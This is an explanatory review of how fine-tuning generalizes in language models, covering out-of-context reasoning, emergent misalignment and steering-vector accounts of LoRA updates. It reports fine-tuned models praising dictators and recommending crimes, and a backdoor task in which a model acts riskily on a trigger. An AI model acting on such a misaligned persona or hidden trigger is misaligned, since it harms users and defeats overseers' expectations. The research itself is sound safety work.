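# Steering-vector explanations of how fine-tuned language models generalize

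## What does fine-tuning generalization mean here?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing. They then usually fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, to give the model a skill, a manner or a rule to follow. Fine-tuning generalizes when it also changes what the model does on prompts unlike those examples. This is usually unsurprising and welcome. For example, a model trained to give polite answers about billing will be polite about deliveries too. But since 2023 researchers have found cases in which narrow training data changed a model in ways not stated in any single example. Several groups have reproduced such changes by adding one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. Researchers still disagree about how much that success explains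 about the training.

### A hidden city and some bad code

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and compass direction between known cities and places with codenames like "City 50337". One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, but enough such circles cross near a single point, Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not rely on a nearby city or a distance memorized in pretraining. They trained ten models on 25,225 examples each, covering five hidden cities. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries,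 the models put 57% of their probability on the right answer.

This is out-of-context reasoning, the use of information spread over the training examples to answer prompts that do not contain it. Treutlein and colleagues define the test in terms of a hidden value *z*, here the identity of the city. Every training document depends on *z* but none states it, and the test questions differ in form from the documents, so only a model that has learned *z* can do well on them. Each training example can carry little evidence about *z*. In another task, the models saw only the outcomes of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Yet for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell which coin had been in the training data from the probabilities the model gave.

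The models probably learned which city it was during training, rather than recalling the distances and doing the geometry when asked. The evidence is that GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. The ability was still unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the simple arithmetic functions in another task, and the researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage such reasoning where safety was at stake.

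In the other case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and no comments disclosing them. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

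### Counting misaligned answers

The same model scored both 20% and 6%, so these rates need careful interpretation. Betley and colleagues set the usual procedure, in which a second language model judges each answer, rating it from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common refinement, in which researchers average all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. With 50 answers to each of the eight questions, a model's rate is based on 400 answers.

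Judges' verdicts on individual answers appear sound where anyone has checked them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared their judge with GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two agreed about misalignment on 97.8% of them. They also scored 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge every time. Misalignment rates are less reliable. When they repeated the insecure-code recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the rate was 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate at a cutoff of 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its own control, on the same questions and with the same judge, is much more reliable.

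### What came before and after

Early examples of out-of-context reasoning were simpler. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that replies in German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. By early 2025, models trained to choose the risky option in many made-up situations had described themselves as risk-takers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe both results in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* and use the risk-taking one, along with the hidden cities, in their own experiments.

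Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields other than code, from health to car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced more misalignment than the insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer and is given no bad examples to copy. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

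Drake and Eberstadt cite a higher rate of misalignment for the next model, about 50% for GPT-4.1 compared with 20% for GPT-4o. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. In one of Nadaf's experiments, it appeared in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and rates across the groups ranged from zero to nearly half.

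### Where a model can change

A transformer, the design behind all these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while the layers between them, small feed-forward networks known as MLPs, work on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model in Nadaf's experiments, the stream holds 5,120 numbers per position and runs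 through 48 layers.

These numbers are activations, and they differ with every prompt. Weights are the stored numbers with which the layers compute, and training changes the weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a low-rank matrix added to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix $W_0$. In the scheme of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the output becomes

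$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $W_0$ stays fixed and training adjusts only *B* and *A*. *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, and the small dimension they share is the rank. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The saving is large. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and LoRA of rank one adjusts 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried, an early hint that fine-tuning may change less than the size of a model suggests.

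Steering leaves the weights alone. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by running a model on a pair of opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A single pair gives a noisy result. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one letter for the behaviour they wanted and one for its opposite:

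$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\right].$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, *p* the question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ the two answers, and $a_L$ the residual stream at layer *L* at the answer letter's position. Both answers follow the same question, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of *v* at every position after the prompt. In one example, they gave Llama 2 a prompt stating that people should eat only dessert at every meal. Adding twice the sycophancy vector produced a reply that called this a great idea, while subtracting the same amount produced one that explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat. Larger multiples reduced the quality of the text.

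Researchers can also find a steering vector by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model itself. They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the vector's entries until the model gives the answers they want. In the version that *Steering Geometry* (2026) evaluates, the tuning raises the probability of the wanted answers and lowers that of the unwanted ones. Because the vector is chosen for its effect on the answers, it need not resemble the difference of means, which captures how two sets of texts differ inside the model. Both kinds of vector have a length and a sign, while "direction" refers only to a line in activation space, regardless of how far or which way the model is moved along it.

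*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning and steering as separate ways to adapt a model. Fine-tuning changes the model permanently, whereas steering can be turned off. It would therefore be surprising if fine-tuning often amounted to steering.

### Three accounts

According to the vector account, fine-tuning generalizes because it in effect adds a steering vector for a general concept. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose this account for out-of-context reasoning. They suggest that the original model already represents the concept and uses that representation in many of its internal processes, and that training only finds a vector that pushes the activations towards it. For example, if "City 50337" stands for Paris, pushing the activations towards Paris wherever the name appears would reduce the model's error on distances to Sydney, and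 would also lead it to answer questions about the local food with French dishes. For models fine-tuned on insecure code, the natural candidate is a persona direction, along which a model's apparent character changes, for example from careful to reckless.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the data instead. Pretraining teaches a model to continue texts by many kinds of people and characters, and they argue that the assistant users talk to is one more character. For any training example with prompt *x* and response *y*, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training then makes the assistant more like that character. For example, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such responses could make the assistant more malicious in other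 ways too. The belief-update account generalizes this idea by treating fine-tuning data as evidence that shifts the model's probabilities over hidden variables, such as who is speaking or which city a codename stands for.

The accumulation account requires neither the concept nor the inference. Under this account, training changes the weights in whatever way reduces error on the narrow task. Because the same weights serve many other purposes, some of these changes also affect unrelated behaviour, and over thousands of steps these side effects add up to a broad change. The form of that change is hard to predict from the content of the data. Drake and Eberstadt discuss a related idea, erosion, in which fine-tuning wears away the effects of alignment training and lets the model drift back towards its earlier state.

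These explanations may not all compete. A vector might be how a model stores a changed belief, or it might fully account for the model's behavior, so that belief adds nothing to the explanation.

### Why the choice matters

How developers should check whether a dataset is dangerous depends on which account is right. If the vector account is right, they should check whether a push along some general direction makes the examples easier to predict, even if the text looks harmless. On the belief-update account, they should ask what the examples are evidence of, which can change while the examples stay the same. Betley and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course. Marks and colleagues use the belief-update account to explain inoculation prompting, which adds a training prompt that asks for or explains the bad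 behaviour so that less of it carries over. On their reading, it works because writing insecure code on request shows only obedience. If generalization is instead an accumulation of side effects, the wording of a prompt should matter less than how heavily the narrow task draws on weights with other uses.

Nadaf points to a sharper disagreement, about what should happen when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over four subjects instead of one. If the data are evidence about an author, misalignment should rise, because bad work in four unrelated fields is a stronger sign of bad character than the same amount of bad work in one field. If misalignment spills over from training on a narrow task, it should fall, because each task now gets a quarter of the training.

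Each explanation also implies a different repair. If fine-tuning added a single vector, a developer can subtract it or block it during training. If it changed a belief, counter-evidence can change the belief back, but later evidence, including a suggestive prompt from a user, can undo that repair. If it caused scattered side effects, there is no single thing to remove, so the developer would have to limit the weight changes in the first place or train the model again. The 200 harmless examples that cured OpenAI's model do not show which explanation is right, since they could have worked as counter-evidence, as a push back along the same direction, or as plain retraining. A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary prompts also may not be cured. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the structure that carried the misalignment, then tested the model with a trigger prompt. In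 that single test, its preference for misaligned answers rose back above the threshold Nadaf had set for a relapse.

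## When does a weight update act like one added vector?

A steering vector is the same for every input, whereas the effect of a weight change depends on the input that the weights multiply. The bias is the only kind of parameter without this dependence. It is a constant that some layers add to their output after multiplying the input by the weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector to such a layer's output is the same as changing its bias. But LoRA normally changes weight matrices and leaves biases alone, so the vector account holds only if a change to a matrix acts at least roughly like a change to a bias. Some of the conditions for this can be worked out with algebra, and the rest depend on the model and the data.

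### Rank one

In the smallest possible LoRA update, the matrix added to the weights is the product of a column *b* and a row $a^\top$. For an input *x*, the output changes by

$$(ba^\top)x = (a\cdot x)\,b.$$

Here $a\cdot x$ is a single number and *b* is a vector. Both *a* and *b* are fixed after training, so the update always shifts the output along the line of *b*, and *x* determines how far and which way. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay et al., 2026) therefore describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

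Suppose $a = (0.1, 0.05, 0)$. The input $(10, 1, 0)$ gives a coefficient of $1 + 0.05 = 1.05$, and the input $(10, -1, 1)$ gives $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The shifts are therefore 1.05*b* and 0.95*b*, so adding *b* to both outputs would be wrong by only about 5%, even though the inputs differ in two of their three coordinates. The coefficients are close because the inputs share a large first coordinate, which has the most weight in *a*, and the third coordinate has no effect.

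For the input $(-10, 1, 0)$ the coefficient is $-1 + 0.05 = -0.95$, so the same weights push the output almost as far in the opposite direction. If *b* pointed from careful towards reckless, this update would make the model more reckless on the first two inputs and more careful on this one, which no single steering vector can do.

### Higher rank and the average input

A LoRA of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such terms:

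$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are the rows of *A* and the $b_i$ the columns of *B*. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets each term as a steering direction with its own input-dependent strength. With two terms, the shifts can already point anywhere in a plane, and nothing in the algebra keeps them on one line.

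They may still be nearly equal if the inputs have enough in common. Let *μ* be the average input, and split each input into *μ* and its deviation from *μ*:

$$BAx = BA\mu + BA(x-\mu).$$

The term $BA\mu$ is the same for every input, and the other term averages to zero. If $BA\mu$ is usually much longer than the other term, the LoRA acts almost like the steering vector $BA\mu$. In the example above, the average of the first two inputs is $(10, 0, 0.5)$, which gives a coefficient of 1, and the deviations contribute only ±0.05. The same split applies to full fine-tuning, with the whole weight change in place of $BA$, because it doesn't require a low rank.

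No other constant does better than $BA\mu$. For any fixed vector *c*, the mean squared error of using *c* in place of the true shifts is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|BAx-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|BA(x-\mu)\|^2 + \|BA\mu-c\|^2,$$

which is smallest when *c* equals $BA\mu$. The error that remains is the variation between inputs. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, obtain the corresponding result for a LoRA's effect on the residual stream, where the shift is no longer a simple matrix product. To a first approximation, the best constant is again the average. They bound its error by the distance between the most dissimilar inputs and the rate at which the shift changes from one input to another.

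Language-model activations often have a large common component. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) finds one in both shallow and deep layers, with most tokens' activations falling on the same side of zero along the average direction. This pattern appears early in pretraining and strengthens later. The size of the common component varies between models. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports a substantial one in the residual streams of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but a much smaller one in Llama 2.

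A large average input doesn't guarantee a large constant part either, because *A* may be insensitive to that average. If *a* were $(0, 1, 0)$, the inputs $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, -1, 1)$ would give coefficients of 1 and −1. These average to zero, so the constant part would vanish even though the inputs share a large first coordinate. The outcome therefore depends on what training puts into *A*, which researchers can find out only by measuring.

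### Collinear, constant and causal

Saying that a fine-tuned model "has learned a steering vector" may mean that its shifts are collinear (they lie on one line), constant (they have the same sign and about the same size), or causal (they produce the new behaviour). These are separate claims, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

To test for collinearity, researchers run the model with and without the update on many inputs and calculate the shift in activations for each input. Principal component analysis then finds the line that accounts for as much of the shifts' squared length as possible. If that line accounts for nearly all of it, the shifts are collinear. The standard method subtracts the average shift first, which would be a mistake here because it would remove the constant part of the shifts. If the update acted almost exactly like a steering vector, only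 noise with no preferred direction would remain.

A more common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two shifts. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so 1.05*b* and 0.01*b* have a cosine of 1, and the cosine measurements on out-of-context tasks cannot show whether the shifts are similar in size. A few extreme coordinates can also inflate the cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates dominated the cosines between activations in every transformer it tested. In the last layer of one of them, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180 while the rest averaged close to zero. Two shifts that both change such a coordinate could have a high cosine but little else in common, so it is worth repeating the measurement without those coordinates.

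Whether the shifts are constant also depends on their lengths. One simple test is to divide the squared length of the average shift by the average squared length of the shifts. This ratio is 1 if all the shifts are identical. It is 0.998 for the inputs $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, -1, 1)$. Adding the input $(-10, 1, 0)$ lowers it to 0.13, although all three shifts still lie exactly on one line. Their average is 0.35*b*, which is too weak for two of the inputs and has the wrong sign for the other.

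Variation in strength also matters when a prompt, rather than training, changes the behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of an instruction in the prompt as a shift in activations and tries to reproduce it with simpler interventions. Vectors of constant strength matched it poorly. A single direction worked better when its strength could vary by token, but this was still too simple for the more complex instructions.

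Neither measure can show causation, since later layers might ignore or cancel even a perfectly constant shift. Testing causation requires an intervention. In a sufficiency test, researchers add the direction to the original model to see whether the behaviour appears. In a necessity test, they remove it during training to see whether the behaviour fails to form, or after training to see whether it disappears. Wang, Engels and colleagues link the geometry to the intervention by extracting a vector from a LoRA's own shifts, scaling it to the LoRA's typical strength, and adding it to the original model. The vector is either the first principal component of the shifts or their average after each is rescaled to length one.

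The vector needs to come from the LoRA itself, because a vector found by other means can reproduce a behaviour without being what fine-tuning added. In the clearest demonstration, Meral and colleagues studied versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with reinforcement learning, one to write legible text in pictures and another to make pictures that people prefer. They averaged the change that each LoRA made to the activations and added only that average to the original model. This closed 62.5% of the gap between the original model's output and the trained model's for the preference version, but only 30.8% for the text version.

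They then used gradient descent to look for constant vectors, the same for every prompt, that would make the original model imitate the trained one. On six image models, these vectors recovered between 90% and 96% of the improvement in reward. For the text version, the researchers removed the component of the fitted vectors along the average difference between the two models' activations, and the remainder kept 96% of the benefit. Constant vectors can thus reproduce almost all of the training's benefit while depending little on the average change that training made to the activations.

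Some of this success comes from how flexible the fitting is. The set for Stable Diffusion contains 188 vectors, spread over the layers and the stages of image generation. When Meral and colleagues replaced the trained LoRAs with random ones of similar effect, fitted vectors still removed 44% and 33% of the error, compared with 86.5% and 69% for the real LoRAs. The vectors' directions also mattered, because random vectors of the same lengths made the pictures much worse. A fair sufficiency test needs both a random vector in the same model and vectors fitted in the same way to a meaningless update as controls.

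### Attention complicates the picture

So far the update has changed one matrix on its own. An attention layer has four kinds, and LoRA may change any of them. At each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at other positions to decide how much weight each should have, adds up the values with those weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$. In linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse, the weight is just the dot product of query and key, so the output at position *i* is

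$$o_i = W_O\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) proves that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix restricts all shifts in the residual stream to a single direction, whatever the data. A rank-one update to the query or key matrix produces shifts whose direction depends on the context.

Writing out the terms shows why. If training adds $ba^\top$ to the value matrix, each value $v_j$ gains $(a\cdot x_j)\,b$, and the output gains

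$$\Big[\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)(a\cdot x_j)\Big]\,W_Ob.$$

Everything in the bracket amounts to one number, so the shift always lies along $W_Ob$. If training adds $ba^\top$ to the query matrix instead, the output gains

$$(a\cdot x_i)\,W_O\sum_j (b\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

Roughly, an attention layer's value and output matrices determine what it writes into the residual stream, while its query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from. When an update changes the query or key matrices, the vector it adds is a mixture of values from the current text, so its direction varies with the text. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this deliberately, with adapters on all four matrices to get steering that varies with context.

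The theorem shows only that the shifts are collinear. The number in the bracket can vary widely and change sign, so even a value update need not resemble a constant vector. Ordinary transformers split attention into several heads, each with its own weights. A rank-one change to a value matrix that serves several heads therefore adds one vector per head, in proportions that vary with the text, so the shifts may not be collinear, whereas a rank-one change to the output matrix keeps them collinear.

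The paper's experiments agree with its proofs. Value and output updates gave exactly rank-one shifts, while query and key updates gave more scattered ones and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour as much. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output changes. Splitting a real LoRA into a steering part and a remainder and studying them separately would therefore be unsafe.

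A shift that starts out the same at every token varies between tokens in later layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then tracked its effect through later layers. One layer later, the shifts at different tokens still had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their average. The cosine fell in higher layers but stayed above 0.3. Low cosines several layers above an update therefore do not rule out a constant shift at the update itself. In the same model, a vector added just before the last layer worked partly through the values of one attention head. Feeding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect.

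### Functions that steering and fine-tuning cannot share

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning in MLP layers, for changes so small that only first-order effects matter. Changing an MLP's input by $\Delta h$ and changing its input weights by $\Delta W$ affect the result through the same formula, except that the first has $W\Delta h$ where the second has $(\Delta W)h$. Changing the MLP's output weights adds another term, which steering can supply only if it acts after the MLP. Steering at the end of a layer can therefore imitate much of what fine-tuning does when the changes are small.

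In that result, "steering" includes adding a vector that can depend on *h*. The paper's main method passes the activations through a small trained adapter and adds the output back to the stream. On average, its accuracy comes within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. Because the adapter can add a different vector for each input, this accuracy is not evidence that a constant vector would be enough.

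Fine-tuning can express some functions that even this flexible kind of steering cannot, and vice versa. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that adds a nonlinear feature $F(x)$ to its input *x*. Let *F* be ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In one dimension the layer computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its graph has slope 2 for positive inputs and slope 1 for negative ones.

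- Fine-tuning the weight on the feature gives $x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This can raise the positive slope to 3 and leave the negative one alone, but it can never change the negative slope.
- Linear steering after the layer gives $\beta\,(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. This can halve both slopes, but the positive slope always remains twice the negative one.
- A constant steering vector gives $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + s$. This moves the whole graph up or down and changes neither slope.

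The limits are less strict in a real model. Fine-tuning can also change the inside of *F*, and with thousands of dimensions *x* and $F(x)$ may be separable. The first-order argument may also fail when changes are large. Still, the example shows that adding a constant cannot change how the model responds to differences between inputs at the point where it is added. Any such change has to come from later layers.

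The same paper includes a version that trains only a fixed vector at each layer, which is the case relevant to the vector account. Across six reasoning tasks, it scored below full fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.6 on Llama-3.2-1B, 3.4 on Qwen 3 4B and 4.7 on Gemma 3 1B. The gap varied a lot between tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vectors matched full fine-tuning at identifying what a pronoun refers to. On Qwen 3 4B, they scored 65.3%, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning, on ListOps, a test of nested operations in which distant parts of the input depend on one another.

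### Trained vectors on mathematics

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, made the most direct comparison between constant vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They froze all of a model's weights, placed one trainable vector at the end of each layer and ran reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it put the right answer in a box. They then repeated the training with a rank-four LoRA instead of the vectors, and again with every weight trainable. They calculate that the vectors add only about 0.0016% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for models trained and tested on the same collection of problems, either GSM8K (school word problems) or the harder MATH.

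| Problems | Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | Vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | Full | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| MATH | None | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH | Vectors | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
| MATH | LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |
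| MATH | Full | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved at least about 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning in every case. The published abstract's claim that they match it is a little generous, because they fell five to seven points short in five of the eight comparisons. LoRA did better than the vectors in six. The vectors slightly beat LoRA in the other two, both on the Instruct model, which was already good at school problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, vectors and LoRA both beat full fine-tuning, but this may be due more to the full fine-tuning run than to the vectors. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters prevented overfitting, and they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

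The conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has rests on an explicit working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. Llama-3.1-8B almost certainly could solve more than 1% of school word problems before training, so some of the improvement over its starting score is probably just learning to give a boxed answer.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows how simple the useful change can be. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers appended "To" to each prompt instead, the original model gained 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A constant vector is well suited to this change because the change is the same for every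 problem.

The effects of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given examples, may be harder to match with a constant vector than those of reinforcement learning. Researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train the hidden-city and insecure-code models. Meral and colleagues tested their fitted vectors on image models that had learned to draw a new person from a few pictures. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. On the image models trained by reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had shown no detectable advantage over the vectors.

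Language models show a similar shortfall. Kunda and colleagues fine-tuned LoRAs to make three small models answer through elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, and converted each LoRA into a constant vector by averaging. The vectors, added at one layer, produced the wanted style 43% of the time on average, alone or in combination, while adding the LoRAs' weight changes together produced it 78% of the time. The comparison favors the LoRAs, which acted at every layer. But the success rate fell less for bullet points, which suit any question (from 94% to 64%), than for analogies, which the model must invent for each question (from 74% to 20%).

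## Can one vector reproduce out-of-context reasoning?

Wang, Engels and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model that then reasons out of context. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and four tasks from earlier studies. Each task has a training set, a validation set of new questions in the same form, and a test set in a different form. One task involves a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

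| Task | The model trains on | The test asks it to |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choosing the risky option every time (or the safe one every time) in made-up situations, with neither option labelled | Describe its own attitude to risk |
| Risk backdoor | Choosing the risky option if a trigger is present and the safe one otherwise | Report that it has a backdoor |
| Locations | Distances and directions between a codenamed city and known cities | Name the city and answer questions about it |
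| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed Python function | Describe the function in words and in code |

The last two tasks are simpler than the originals in *Connecting the Dots*, where each model had to learn five cities or 19 functions at once. Here each run dealt with one city, such as Tokyo, or one function, such as $f(x) = 3x + 2$. With only one codename to learn, a model could favour Tokyo on every prompt without increasing its training loss, so the simpler version makes it easier for a single vector to work.

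### One layer works better than all of them

The researchers trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLP blocks but not on attention. One version changed all the MLP matrices in every layer. The other changed only the last matrix of one layer's MLP, so they could see exactly what the LoRA added.

On the choice task, a LoRA on a single layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as the one on all layers, and layers around 22 did best. The model could learn the function $3x + 2$ with a LoRA on any one of a range of early and middle layers, and layer 2 worked best. For Tokyo, only layers 14 to 16 gave more than trivial test accuracy.

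On both codename tasks, the all-layer LoRA, which is the more usual kind, failed the test almost completely in Gemma. Wang and colleagues think that single-layer training probably helps by preventing overfitting. The all-layer failure limits what their results can explain. The GPT-3.5 models in *Connecting the Dots* did learn cities and functions, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained them by a method that outsiders cannot inspect. The single-layer LoRA shows one way a model can learn a hidden city, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 learned it that way.

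### Forty shifts on one line

To see what a single-layer LoRA adds, the researchers ran two texts through the model and recorded the difference the LoRA made to the MLP's output at the last 20 tokens of each. One text was a training example, and the other was a passage, unrelated to any of the tasks, about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before the battle of Trafalgar. They skipped the earliest tokens, where the differences were sometimes much larger. This gave 40 vectors, and so 780 pairs, for each of the three tasks without a backdoor. Almost all the pairs had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1.

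A rank-64 LoRA can spread its shifts over 64 dimensions, so the method did not force them onto one line. The line also did not depend on the subject of the text, since it was the same for a naval chase as for the training example.

But the absolute value of a cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' signs or lengths, so shifts of *v* and −*v* would count as a perfect match. The 40-token comparison therefore shows that the shifts are collinear, but not whether they are constant. Wang and colleagues allow for shifts that vary when they write that the LoRA has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction".

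*Interim Research Report*, an earlier account of the risk experiments, has somewhat better evidence on the sign. It compares the shifts at about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry, in a model trained to make safe choices. It reports cosines close to 1, except at the first token, and doesn't mention absolute values. So in that model the LoRA apparently pushed in the same direction at almost every token, though perhaps by different amounts.

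### Extracting a vector and training one

The researchers next tested whether a vector along the shared line could reproduce the behaviour. They extracted the vector from the LoRA's shifts at 20 tokens, using either the first principal component or the rescaled average. They set its strength by projecting the LoRA's shifts onto it and averaging the results. If the shifts had pointed both ways equally often, that average would have been close to zero and the vector would have had almost no effect. A vector that works is therefore indirect evidence that most of the shifts point the same way, at least on the text used to extract it.

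For the function $3x + 2$, extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized worse overall. The averaging must discard something that matters for this task, perhaps the variation in strength between tokens or the small part of each shift that lies outside the shared direction.

Vectors trained from scratch by gradient descent did better. The researchers used the same training examples and started from a random vector of length one. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as the LoRAs on the test. This is the paper's best evidence that one vector can produce out-of-context reasoning.

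However, the experimenters added the vectors only at certain tokens. In the choice task, they used the last token before the answer, and in the city and function tasks, they used only the tokens of the codename. They thus decided which word should acquire a new meaning, whereas a LoRA is trained without that help. A vector at "City 12345" works like a dictionary entry for that name, which is narrower than a general change to the model's thinking.

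Adding a constant vector moves Gemma's residual stream further at some tokens than at others. This is because Gemma normalizes the output of each MLP before adding it to the stream, and the researchers added their vectors before that step, which divides by the output's overall size. According to *Interim Research Report*, they chose this point because vectors in the stream had lengths above 3,000 and training was more stable on the smaller MLP outputs.

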